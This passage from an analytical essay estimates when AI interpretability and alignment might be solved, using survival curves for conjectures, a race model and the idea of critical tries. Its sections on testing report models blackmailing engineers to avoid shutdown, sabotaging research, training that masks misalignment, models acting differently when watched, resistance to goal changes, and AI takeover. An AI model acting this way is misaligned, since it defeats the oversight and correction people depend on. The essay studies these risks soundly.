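The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The correction was only partial, so the true rate could be higher.

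This method is very simple. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said that the field's work towards near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem. Simple methods have done well on other known faults too. One such method is the linear probe, a formula fitted to labelled examples that turns a network's activity into a score. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples.

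Probes need labelled examples, which people may not have for a new kind of fault. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried using a model's neurons, the individual units of the network, as detectors. These need no extra training and generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

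Researchers have already reached one possible target, which is to detect some known faults better than chance. Reliable detection is much harder when the fault is rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of dishonest answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 is dishonest, a million answers contain 100 dishonest ones. The detector flags 90 of those and about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1% of the answers it flags are dishonest.

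Anthropic has also tested detection by having one team secretly give a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and asking other teams to find it. Several teams found it, and Amodei reports that some made good use of interpretability tools. Shone and Dunlap likewise found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours that researchers have trained into a model. These are the right kind of experiment for judging the 2027 goal, but a deliberately planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose during ordinary training.

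### Explaining one behaviour

Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found that a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with a feature for "capital" to produce "Austin". They call such a chain a circuit. By April 2025 they had found only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, but Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

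Researchers have since automated more of this work. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a procedure that finds the neurons responsible for a behaviour. They also found that explanations in terms of neurons can be as compact as those in terms of a sparse autoencoder's features, so researchers don't have to train an autoencoder first.

In November 2026, Anthropic published more evidence in favour of studying neurons. Researchers had largely given up on this because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked instead at what each neuron adds to the model's output, and checked its conclusions by switching neurons off. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron responds both to a question about the password-cracking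 tool John the Ripper and to one about the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. The neuron adds the word "John" in both cases.

A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them were related to the fact. An explanation of even one simple answer may therefore be long, but people can read it.

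Researchers can easily find explanations that look right but are wrong. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that matched the emotions in the pictures, because they had made so many comparisons that some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In a network with a million neurons, a test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would falsely link about 1,000 neurons to any concept.

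Experiments like Shone and Dunlap's, which switched neurons off, can rule out many of these mistakes. The same check would be useful for newer tools, such as one from Anthropic that trains Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text, because a fluent translation could still be wrong.

Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs to find out why a model misbehaved, for instance after it attacked real computer systems. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems.

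### Explaining a whole model

Anthropic's 2023 forecast that the main remaining obstacle was engineering has not held up well. Its researchers did scale up sparse autoencoders, and found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them.

The features may not be the right ones, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew in advance. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Real models could be easier or harder than the artificial data, but a result this low makes it risky to measure progress by counting features.

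Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that it had been measuring the wrong thing. Its researchers had mostly tracked how accurately the features reconstructed a network's activity, and didn't know how much a given improvement mattered. In December 2025 the team announced that it had shifted from trying to explain networks almost completely to work with a measurable benefit for safety. Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that a near-complete explanation still feels "far out of reach", but they don't rule out that this approach would work with more time and investment.

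One reader objected that plans chosen to pay off within ten years would have excluded the work of Newton and Darwin. Whether or not the objection is fair, understanding neural networks may now take more years because two leading teams are putting less effort into explaining whole models, even if the problem is no harder than it looked before.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misjudged the problem. Cammarata studied neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Roughly 90% of these responses had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only 1.7% of neurons had counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

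The models, tools and standards all differed, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure three years of progress. Cammarata thinks many neurons only seemed to have unrelated functions because nobody had watched them develop. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then during training also to "diy", and later to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its functions unrelated. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one function.

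In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's colleagues (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested the idea in more detail on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each one. A second model then used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would respond.

- It could tell a passage that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's job.
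- Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. Filling in values simulated from the description repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired, when the neuron was responding strongly.

To show that people can explain the whole model, researchers would have to replace all its neurons this way at once and check whether the model still worked. Small errors in each neuron could add up and make the copy useless. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even if Cammarata's estimate is right, between 65,000 and 130,000 of their positive or negative responses are still unexplained.

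Tigges and colleagues also report that the model performs almost as well when they remove the weakest 92% of the responses in its specialised parts, which would leave much less to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each word or piece of a word rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Other families show smaller increases. This is a good reason to doubt that whole models get easier to explain as they grow, but it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

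Goodfire's results also come from models that anyone can download. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results carry over to models with unpublished designs.

Lindsey's announcement came weeks after these results, but it shouldn't be read as a judgment of them. Anthropic's priorities had changed over the preceding year, so most of the change came before Cammarata's essay.

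### Worms, cells and networks

Biologists have been trying to explain a much smaller network, the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram of it. Forty years later, biologists still can't fully explain the worm's behaviour from the diagram, so explaining a network of 1.6 million neurons might seem hopeless.

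But the worm's diagram shows only which neurons connect, not how strongly one affects another, and it omits the chemical signals that worm neurons exchange outside these connections. AI researchers have every weight from the start. They can record every neuron at once, change any value and run the same input again, and Amodei notes that data are much easier to collect from artificial networks than from brains. Biologists therefore spent some of the 40 years on a measurement problem that AI researchers don't have. Artificial neurons are also far simpler than living ones.

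A comparison with cell biology is less encouraging. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, and didn't know what 149 of them did. They had the complete genetic sequence and could remove any gene to see whether the cell needed it to grow, but that often didn't show why the cell needed it. Switching off a neuron in a neural network can likewise show whether the network needs it without showing why.

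AI researchers have the further difficulty that their object of study keeps changing, whereas biologists can still study the same worm they studied in 1986. If explaining a model takes three years and developers replace their best model every six months, the explanation will describe a model six generations old. If AI agents cut the work to four months, researchers could finish before the next model arrived. How long it takes to explain each new model in full may therefore matter more than when researchers first manage to do it.

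### Applying the conjecture rules

None of these forecasts is based on past solution times. Amodei extrapolated from recent progress in interpretability, and Lindsey described one team's plans. Because there is little data on solution times outside mathematics, the rules for conjectures can give only a rough comparison. The table applies them to Amodei's two targets as of April 2025, when he was writing. He dates the early period of the field from 2014 and the first work on language models at Anthropic from 2021.

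| Rule | Chance by the end of 2027 | Chance by April 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 117 years | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| Solution rate of 0.01 a year | 2.7% | 9.5% |
| Age-based rule, counting from 2014 | 20% | 48% |
| Age-based rule, counting from 2021 | 40% | 71% |

If "bet strongly" means a probability of about 80%, Amodei was more confident than any of these rules would justify. The age-based rule gives an 80% chance of a solution within ten years only if the problem is two and a half years old, which would mean work on it began in late 2022. His forecast therefore depends on the recent discoveries being unusually good evidence that a solution is near. The circuits he cites are good evidence that researchers will soon be able to explain single behaviours, but he bet on reliable diagnosis, where simple probes have often done better than the methods he was describing.

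## Whether alignment is defined well enough to count as one problem

The calculations for alignment and interpretability treated each as a single problem with a starting date and a recognisable solution. Famous conjectures fit that description. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, it meant the same thing for the next 167 years, and in November 2026 a computer could check a proof of it.

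Researchers could date the alignment problem from 1960 or from 2022, they disagree about what a solution would have to do, and no test would convince all of them that they had one. Asking how long alignment will take to solve may be like asking a doctor in 1700 how long it would take to cure fever. Fever turned out to be a symptom of many diseases, and doctors can now cure only some of them. More data on past cures would not have improved the doctor's estimate, because there was no single date to estimate.

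### Fields without a paradigm

The historian Thomas Kuhn described fields in this condition in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He used "paradigm" to mean the theories, methods and model solutions that researchers in a field share, which give them puzzles to work on and a standard for judging solutions. Before a field has a paradigm, researchers form competing schools and keep arguing about the foundations. One of Kuhn's examples is electricity in the early eighteenth century, when leading experimenters disagreed widely about what it was. Benjamin Franklin's work later gave most of them a common theory.

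Some alignment researchers say the same of their own field. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note about the research group Dovetail, applies the term to alignment and to agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. According to the note, researchers in these fields agree on a cluster of problems that need a paradigm, but they have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods. Many of Dovetail's research problems therefore consist of finding definitions.

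Experts also disagree about how hard the problem is. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records an August 2026 debate in which Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was probably beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety startup Resolution, signalled strong disagreement. Mathematicians disagree about how hard P versus NP is too, but they would all recognise a correct proof.

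### How a vague problem breaks a survival curve

To put a problem on a survival curve, a researcher needs to know when it started and ended, and it has to remain the same problem in between.

The choice of starting date moved one rule's forecast for alignment from 7% to 56%. A vague problem is even harder to date, because it may not be clearly stated until someone solves it. People had wanted unbreakable codes for more than two thousand years when, in 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what it means for an encrypted message to reveal nothing useful to an eavesdropper with limited computing power. The same paper gave a method that met the definition, assuming that a certain mathematical problem is hard. The solution therefore took zero years counting from the definition, or more than two thousand counting from when people first wanted such codes. If alignment is solved in this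 way, counting from its first clear statement will also give zero years.

Wrongly recording problems as solved can distort the curve just as much. Suppose a set of problems has a true solution rate of 0.01 a year, and judges also wrongly declare 1% of the open problems solved each year. The measured rate is then 0.02, and the half-life appears to be 35 years instead of 69. Mathematicians catch most false proofs by reading them, but alignment researchers could all accept a method whose failures they have had no chance to observe.

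The goal also changes as AI systems become more capable. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the training Anthropic used to make Claude 4 harmless consisted of ordinary chats. This had been enough while people mostly used models for chat, but not once models began using software tools to act on their own. In tests with fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Someone who had recorded the problem as solved in the chat era would have had to reopen it, and a survival curve cannot show a solved problem becoming unsolved.

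*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that current models are pretty well aligned and that future ones are a serious worry. These opinions would be separate entries on such a curve. A forecaster might do better to ask how likely alignment methods are to keep working. If the methods have a 95% chance of working on each new generation of models, and the chances are independent, they have only about a 60% chance of working on ten generations in a row.

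Alignment may also split into several problems. Suppose there are three, each with a constant solution rate of 0.01 a year.

- If people need to solve all three, the average wait is 183 years. The first solution takes 33 years on average because any of the three could fall, the next takes another 50, and the last takes another 100.
- If solving any one of them is enough, the average wait is 33 years.

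A forecaster who counted alignment as one problem would have said 100 years in both cases.

Parts of alignment could turn out to be impossible, or to rest on a false assumption, as the search for the ether did. Hisano and Sornette count a disproof as a solution, which makes sense for a conjecture because mathematicians want to know whether it is true. A proof that nobody can align a system far more capable than people would settle that question too, but it would not give anyone an aligned system. Without such a proof, every year of failure makes impossibility more likely. If a problem has an 80% chance of being solvable, and a solvable problem has a 1% chance of being solved each year, the chance that it is solvable falls to 71% after 50 years without success.

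An impossibility proof can also lead researchers to change the question. RESI (the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence), a nonprofit led by researchers from cryptography and other fields, expects some impossibility results to have this effect. In cryptography, for example, Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that perfect secrecy requires a secret key at least as long as the message, which is usually impractical. Cryptographers later settled for secrecy against eavesdroppers with limited computing power, a goal that Goldwasser and Micali made precise. It is unclear whether a survival curve should treat these as one problem or two.

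### Replies to the objection

Dearnaley, whose essay compared alignment with steam engines and the Apollo program, thinks the field may now be acquiring a paradigm, or perhaps two related ones, one for alignment and one for interpretability. He remembers when most researchers were trying to clarify basic concepts and many privately thought one another's work was pointless. Now they share tests, experimental methods and deliberately misaligned models to practise on.

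They also have some theories that make predictions. One is that a language model can play many characters, and that training changes which one it tends to play. In February 2025, researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code had made it malicious on unrelated subjects. By June, several teams had traced this to a malicious character inside the model and shown how to reverse the change. Kuhn would probably have seen this as a field solving a puzzle its members agreed on.

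This is good evidence that researchers increasingly agree on how to study current models, but weaker evidence about superintelligence. Researchers who expect new difficulties there could accept all of these results and still say that the main problem has no paradigm.

Another reply is that some conjectures also needed ideas that did not exist when mathematicians posed them. Henri Poincaré posed his conjecture in 1904, Richard Hamilton introduced the main tool for proving it, Ricci flow, in 1982, and the proof came about 20 years later. The survival curves for conjectures include many such waits, so a lack of methods is no reason to leave alignment out of the comparison. But Poincaré's question stayed the same while mathematicians developed the tools. Alignment researchers may need new concepts just to state their question, and the waiting times for conjectures don't include that step.

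The most practical reply is that engineers often make things safe without finding a single solution, as they did with steam boilers. A historian could still date the achievement to the year in which explosions fell below some threshold, such as one per 10,000 boilers. A different threshold would give a different date, but anyone with the records could check either date.

Dearnaley expects alignment to go this way. RESI answers that testing can find failures but cannot show that an important class of failures is absent. Engineers could count boiler explosions, whereas a threshold for alignment would have to cover failures that nobody has seen yet and that people might not survive. The engineering approach therefore works better for common faults than for rare catastrophes.

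### Why checkable answers matter

AI has solved famous mathematical problems quickly, partly because a computer can check a proof written in a language like Lean. An AI system can make thousands of attempts, and nobody has to read the ones that fail. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 came with a complete Lean proof.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed this for OpenAI's results. An expert can make this check for a conjecture by comparing the formal statement with the informal one, which everyone already understands, but writing a correct statement of the alignment problem could be most of the work of solving it.

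Without a proof, developers rely on tests, which sample a model's behaviour. If a model passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million similar tasks, and the estimate doesn't cover situations unlike the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues showed that a good score can be misleading. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different kinds of examples.

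| Training examples | Rate of misaligned behaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the improved data | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the score but did not reduce misaligned behaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. The advice examples involved quite different situations, and the model trained on them also did better in the audits. It matched the result from 85 million tokens of dilemmas with only 3 million tokens of training text.

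The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it partly on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those dilemmas. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the test, yet Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out that it would choose catastrophic action in some situation.

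The same examples of good behaviour can even teach two models different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they were meant to behave, then gave them all the same examples. Models trained on different documents could learn different values from those examples. Developers therefore can't tell what a model has learned just by checking that it behaves well on its training cases. A proof is easier to trust in this respect, because its validity doesn't depend on how it was found.

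### Whether AI's speed in mathematics will carry over

The best evidence that AI agents will be able to fix well-defined alignment failures comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, AI agents worked on ten known faults, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a model for about 30 minutes and used the scores to improve it. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents people's ideas to start from did not help.

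These fixes carried over to audits, unlike training on similar dilemmas, so working towards a score doesn't always produce a narrow fix. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that already had public benchmarks. They contrast these faults with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing a more capable system or getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Three days after the Riemann proof, Snider argued in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026) that AI had become superhuman at research before it could act widely in the real world, and that this order was lucky for safety. Claude had also worked on the proof without cheating or giving up. Snider thinks a system that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network.

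A commenter replied that this depends on whether a solution exists. If robust alignment is much harder than P versus NP, or is impossible, the proof mainly shows that dangerous systems are closer. Snider's analogy has another weakness. Lean could reject every wrong step in the Riemann proof, but researchers can only partly check explanations of features.

Mathematics could also help alignment directly. In *Import AI 478*, Jack Clark (2026) describes how Resolution used AI agents to write a computer-checked proof of a major theorem in geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities. A researcher prepared a 112-page plan with the agents' help, and the agents carried it out in about a week for an estimated $135,000. Resolution is using the result to develop a theory of how neural networks learn. AI should speed up proving theorems like this one as much as it speeds up other mathematics, but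 only experiments can show whether real networks meet the theorems' assumptions.

Other alignment work is harder to hand over to AI. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making a particular AI system more aligned. Current AI is best suited to running experiments. Choosing the measure is often the hardest part of experimental research, and Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take it over separately from the rest.

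*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) makes a similar distinction. People can give a task even to an AI system they don't trust if the score is easy to check. But it is hard to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, which is what people most need to know about alignment.

The work that AI can't speed up limits the total gain. If AI did half of alignment research 100 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, overall progress would be just under twice as fast. If AI could do 90% of the work that fast, overall progress would be about nine times as fast. Nobody has measured what share of alignment research has checkable answers, so a forecaster can't simply apply the speed-up from mathematics.

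Research to make AI more capable may gain more from AI's help than alignment research does. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter, and they can measure both. Patel quotes Toby Ord as saying there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions, and replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. This is a good reply for work with a clear target, but in alignment somebody still has to choose the target.

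It can also take a long time to learn whether a new concept is useful. In Patel's June 2026 interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, they discussed how checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. Faster AI might shorten that wait, but a definition of alignment that seems right could still take years to test.

### Parts that someone could time

Some parts of alignment are already close to having a date, a statement and a test. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically by studying its internal structure. As Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the plan, researchers would:

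1. watch for structure that appears in the model during training
2. use that structure to improve an estimate of how the model behaves
3. estimate the chance of catastrophic failure on the inputs the model is likely to receive
4. train the model to reduce that estimate.

This could reveal failures too rare to appear in tests. If a model fails once in a billion tasks, a million tests have only a 0.1% chance of including a failure. Under the centre's matching sampling principle, these estimates should be at least as accurate as those from running the model on random inputs for the same computing time. Anyone could check this on small networks by running enough random inputs to find the true answer.

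| Part of alignment | Possible starting date | Possible test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known fault, such as deception | Publication of a benchmark | The fix also works in audits that its developers have not seen |
| Finding faults that researchers have hidden in models | Publication of the rules and models | Outside teams find an agreed share of the faults |
| Estimating rare failures from a model's structure | Publication of the required accuracy | The method meets it on networks that others choose afterwards |
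| Proving a theorem about how networks learn | Publication of the formal statement | A computer checks the proof |

More problems of this kind may follow. RESI wants to define safety goals precisely and find out which of them are achievable. In September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, the institute will bypass academic peer review to publish ideas as fast as possible. Anyone measuring how long it takes to solve a problem would then need another way to decide when a solution counts as accepted.

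Researchers could fix a list of such problems in advance and keep even the abandoned ones on it. If the list had 50 problems with a half-life of two years, about 15 would be solved in the first year, enough to estimate the solution rate to within about 25%. Solving 15 of Sempere's 206 conjectures would take more than seven years at a rate of 0.01 per conjecture per year.

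## What a deadline and few chances to fail change

Even if we knew the exact solution rate for alignment, we would not know whether a solution will come in time. A 30-year wait would be fine if AI systems too powerful to correct were a century away, but much too long if they were five years away.

### A race between two rates

Let *h* be the chance per year that researchers solve alignment, if it is still unsolved. Let *d* be the chance per year that dangerous AI arrives, if it has not arrived yet. Dangerous AI means a system so powerful that people could not undo the damage if it were misaligned. If both rates are constant and independent, we can calculate how likely each is to come first.

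1. The chance that neither has happened by year *t* is e^(−*ht*) × e^(−*dt*), or e^(−(*h*+*d*)*t*).
2. For the solution to come first at year *t*, neither can have happened before then, and researchers must find the solution at that point. The rate at which this happens is *h*e^(−(*h*+*d*)*t*).
3. Adding this up over all future years gives *h*/(*h* + *d*).

If *h* is 0.01, Hisano and Sornette's rate for famous conjectures, and *d* is 0.1, the chance that the solution comes first is 0.01/0.11, or 9%. A 90% chance requires *h* to be nine times *d*, or 0.9 here, which is a half-life of about nine months.

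Nobody has measured *d*. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* suggested a median of three years until AGI, which corresponds to a constant rate of 0.23 a year. Since AGI might not be dangerous in this sense, *d* could be lower. The top two rows of the table use solution rates for conjectures. The bottom row uses 0.09, the constant rate that gives a 37% chance of a solution within five years. That chance comes from the most optimistic rule applied to alignment earlier.

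| Solution rate *h* | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.1 | *d* = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0059 (half-life of 117 years) | 11% | 6% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 17% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.09 | 64% | 47% | 28% |

With a constant *d*, dangerous AI could arrive next month. If everyone knew instead that it would arrive in exactly ten years, the chance of solving alignment first would be 9.5% for an *h* of 0.01, almost the same as before. For an *h* of 0.9, the chance would rise from 90% to more than 99.9%, so a known date mainly helps if research is fast.

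Uncertainty about the rates also matters. Suppose *d* is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, which averages 0.1. With *h* at 0.01, the chance that the solution comes first is 33% in one case and 5% in the other, for an average of 19%. This is about twice the 9% that the average rate gives. But if *h* rises and falls in proportion to *d*, because AI progress drives both, the chance is 9% in both cases, so the uncertainty doesn't raise it.

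### Deadlines and crash programmes

A deadline might raise *h* by leading governments to spend more. The usual example is the Apollo programme. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon before the end of the decade, and NASA did so in July 1969. About 400,000 people worked on it at its peak.

Kennedy had asked his advisers for a space goal that the United States could reach first, so he chose a Moon landing partly because it looked feasible. Rockets had already reached orbit, and the physics needed to plan a route to the Moon was centuries old. Apollo is therefore good evidence that a deadline and a large budget can speed up engineering, but weaker evidence that they can produce a missing theory.

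The US "war on cancer" went worse. President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. The money paid for a lot of useful biology, but in 1971 researchers did not know which genes turn a healthy cell cancerous, so they could not have put thousands of people to work on drugs that target those genes.

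Two famous programmes suggest when extra people help, though they can't show how well deadlines work on average. Some work can be split among many people, but other work must be done in order because each step depends on the result of the last. Suppose a project needs 8,000 person-years of work that people can divide freely, plus five years of steps that must be done in order.

| People | Time needed | Chance that dangerous AI has not arrived by then, *d* = 0.1 |
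|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 years | 27% |
| 8,000 | 6 years | 55% |
| 80,000 | 5.1 years | 60% |

Adding people cannot raise the chance above 61%, because it doesn't shorten the five years. The formula *h*/(*h* + *d*) leaves out this limit, since it approaches 100% as *h* grows.

The alignment researcher Nate Soares drew this distinction in a 2022 essay. He argued that research that brings AGI closer can do harm even if it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. Adding people later can make up for lost time on work that can be divided, but not on work that must be done in sequence.

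Testing models for known faults is easy to divide among many people, but developing a theory of how networks form goals might not be, if each idea depends on the one before. AI could speed up some of these steps by thinking faster than people, but it would still have to wait for training runs to finish and for the effects of a released model to appear.

Deadlines have so far worked better for capabilities than for alignment. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company met its goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted only ten months of its planned four years, so its deadline was never really tested.

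### Getting it right without a real test

The race formula assumes that any solution researchers find will work. Mathematicians who find an error in a proof can try again, but alignment researchers may not get another chance after what they call the first critical try, the first time a method must work on an AI system powerful enough that failure could not be undone.

If researchers have an 80% chance of finding a method in time, and the method has an 80% chance of working when they try it, the overall chance is 64%. If the method is 95% reliable, a 90% overall chance requires *h* to be 18 times *d* instead of nine times.

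*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the lack of retries as more serious than the lack of time. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It makes two claims:

- With a hundred years and unlimited retries, people probably wouldn't have much trouble solving the problem.
- With three hundred years but no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter, they would very likely agree on a wrong answer.

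The argument is that scientists are usually wrong at first, until the evidence forces them to change their minds. In astronomy, for example, people agreed that the Sun goes around the Earth until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. With superintelligence, the evidence that they were wrong would be a disaster with no survivors.

The comparison is partly sound, because careful people can agree on a wrong theory for a long time when they can't get the decisive evidence. Ptolemy's Earth-centred system dates from about 150 CE, and it was still standard when Copernicus published his alternative in 1543. Astronomers also had a good reason to reject Copernicus. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, and nobody managed to measure such a shift until 1838.

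But Jupiter's moons, which Galileo saw in 1610, did not settle whether the Earth moves. They also fitted Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. Johannes Kepler had worked out in 1609 that Mars follows an ellipse around the Sun, using measurements that Brahe made without a telescope. Most astronomers accepted a moving Earth well before 1838, largely because Kepler's and Newton's theories predicted the planets so well. Astronomers corrected the consensus by patiently studying ordinary data, and alignment researchers can collect plenty of ordinary data from weaker AI systems. Unlike planets, though, some AI models behave differently when someone is watching them.

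Physicists have also made correct predictions far beyond what they could test, as Einstein did with gravitational waves. But he had precise equations, which alignment researchers lack, and even good equations can leave something out. In 1954 a US hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the lithium fuel. The record does not show that theories generally fail their first real test, but a field without a well-tested theory can take little reassurance from it.

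### The steam engine essay and its critics

Dickens argues that people could fail at alignment even if it is only as hard as the steam engine, one of the easier levels on Olah's scale. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. His vehicle had no brakes, which no steam pump had needed, and it allegedly crashed into a wall. Dickens asks the reader to imagine building that vehicle in 1765, knowing that any mistake will be fatal.

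In Dickens's version for AI, a company builds a system slightly too weak to threaten everyone, fixes its faults, and moves on to superintelligence. The old methods fail on the new system, though a little more tinkering would have fixed them. But the new system is clever enough to pass the tests, so the company never learns that the methods need more work. Alternatively, the company knows what to do but skips it because a competitor is close behind. Dickens puts the chance that misalignment causes human extinction at about 10%, even if alignment is easy and the methods do carry over to superintelligence.

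Several commenters thought this assumed that alignment was harder than the steam engine. One argued that if alignment is as easy as the steam engine, nobody has to get it right first time. If current approaches work, superintelligence will be a larger version of systems that developers have already trained many times. A new kind of fault could appear at any step, but this doesn't make one likely at the next step, especially after several steps without one.

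We can quantify this reply with Laplace's rule. If the same methods had worked on ten generations of models in a row, the rule would give a 1 in 12 chance that they fail on the eleventh. But the rule assumes that all the trials are alike, and Dickens argues that one of them won't be. The first system that could escape human control is also the first that could gain so much by hiding its faults until it has the chance to escape. The more that system differs from the one before it, the less practice on weaker models will help.

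Another commenter asked about a model that is imperfectly aligned but wants to improve, and regards its faults as bad habits. Someone replied that such a model would correct mistakes in how it pursued its goal, but not a mistake in the goal itself. If developers had given it a goal that only resembled human flourishing, it would get better at pursuing that goal and might resist attempts to change it.

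### More than one critical try

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith asks whether a first critical try has to happen. He places that try at the point where a single AI system could take over the world if it chose to. AI systems might never reach that point if enough power stayed spread among people, institutions and defensive technologies. In terms of the race, better defences lower *d* without slowing AI down.

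Stopping a group of AI systems from being able to take over together would be harder than stopping a single system. People may need some powerful systems to guard against others, and if the guards joined the takeover, nobody could stop it. Preventing the systems from coordinating would help, but people could also lose control if many systems sought power separately at about the same time.

Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes do get complicated things right the first time, such as the Moon landing. NASA managed it by learning from safer situations that were similar enough to the landing. Apollo 8 orbited the Moon in December 1968, and Apollo 10 rehearsed almost everything except the landing the following May. Weaker AI systems may not be similar enough to stronger ones, or may mislead the people studying them. People may also not recognise the critical moment when it comes, and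 it could be the first of several.

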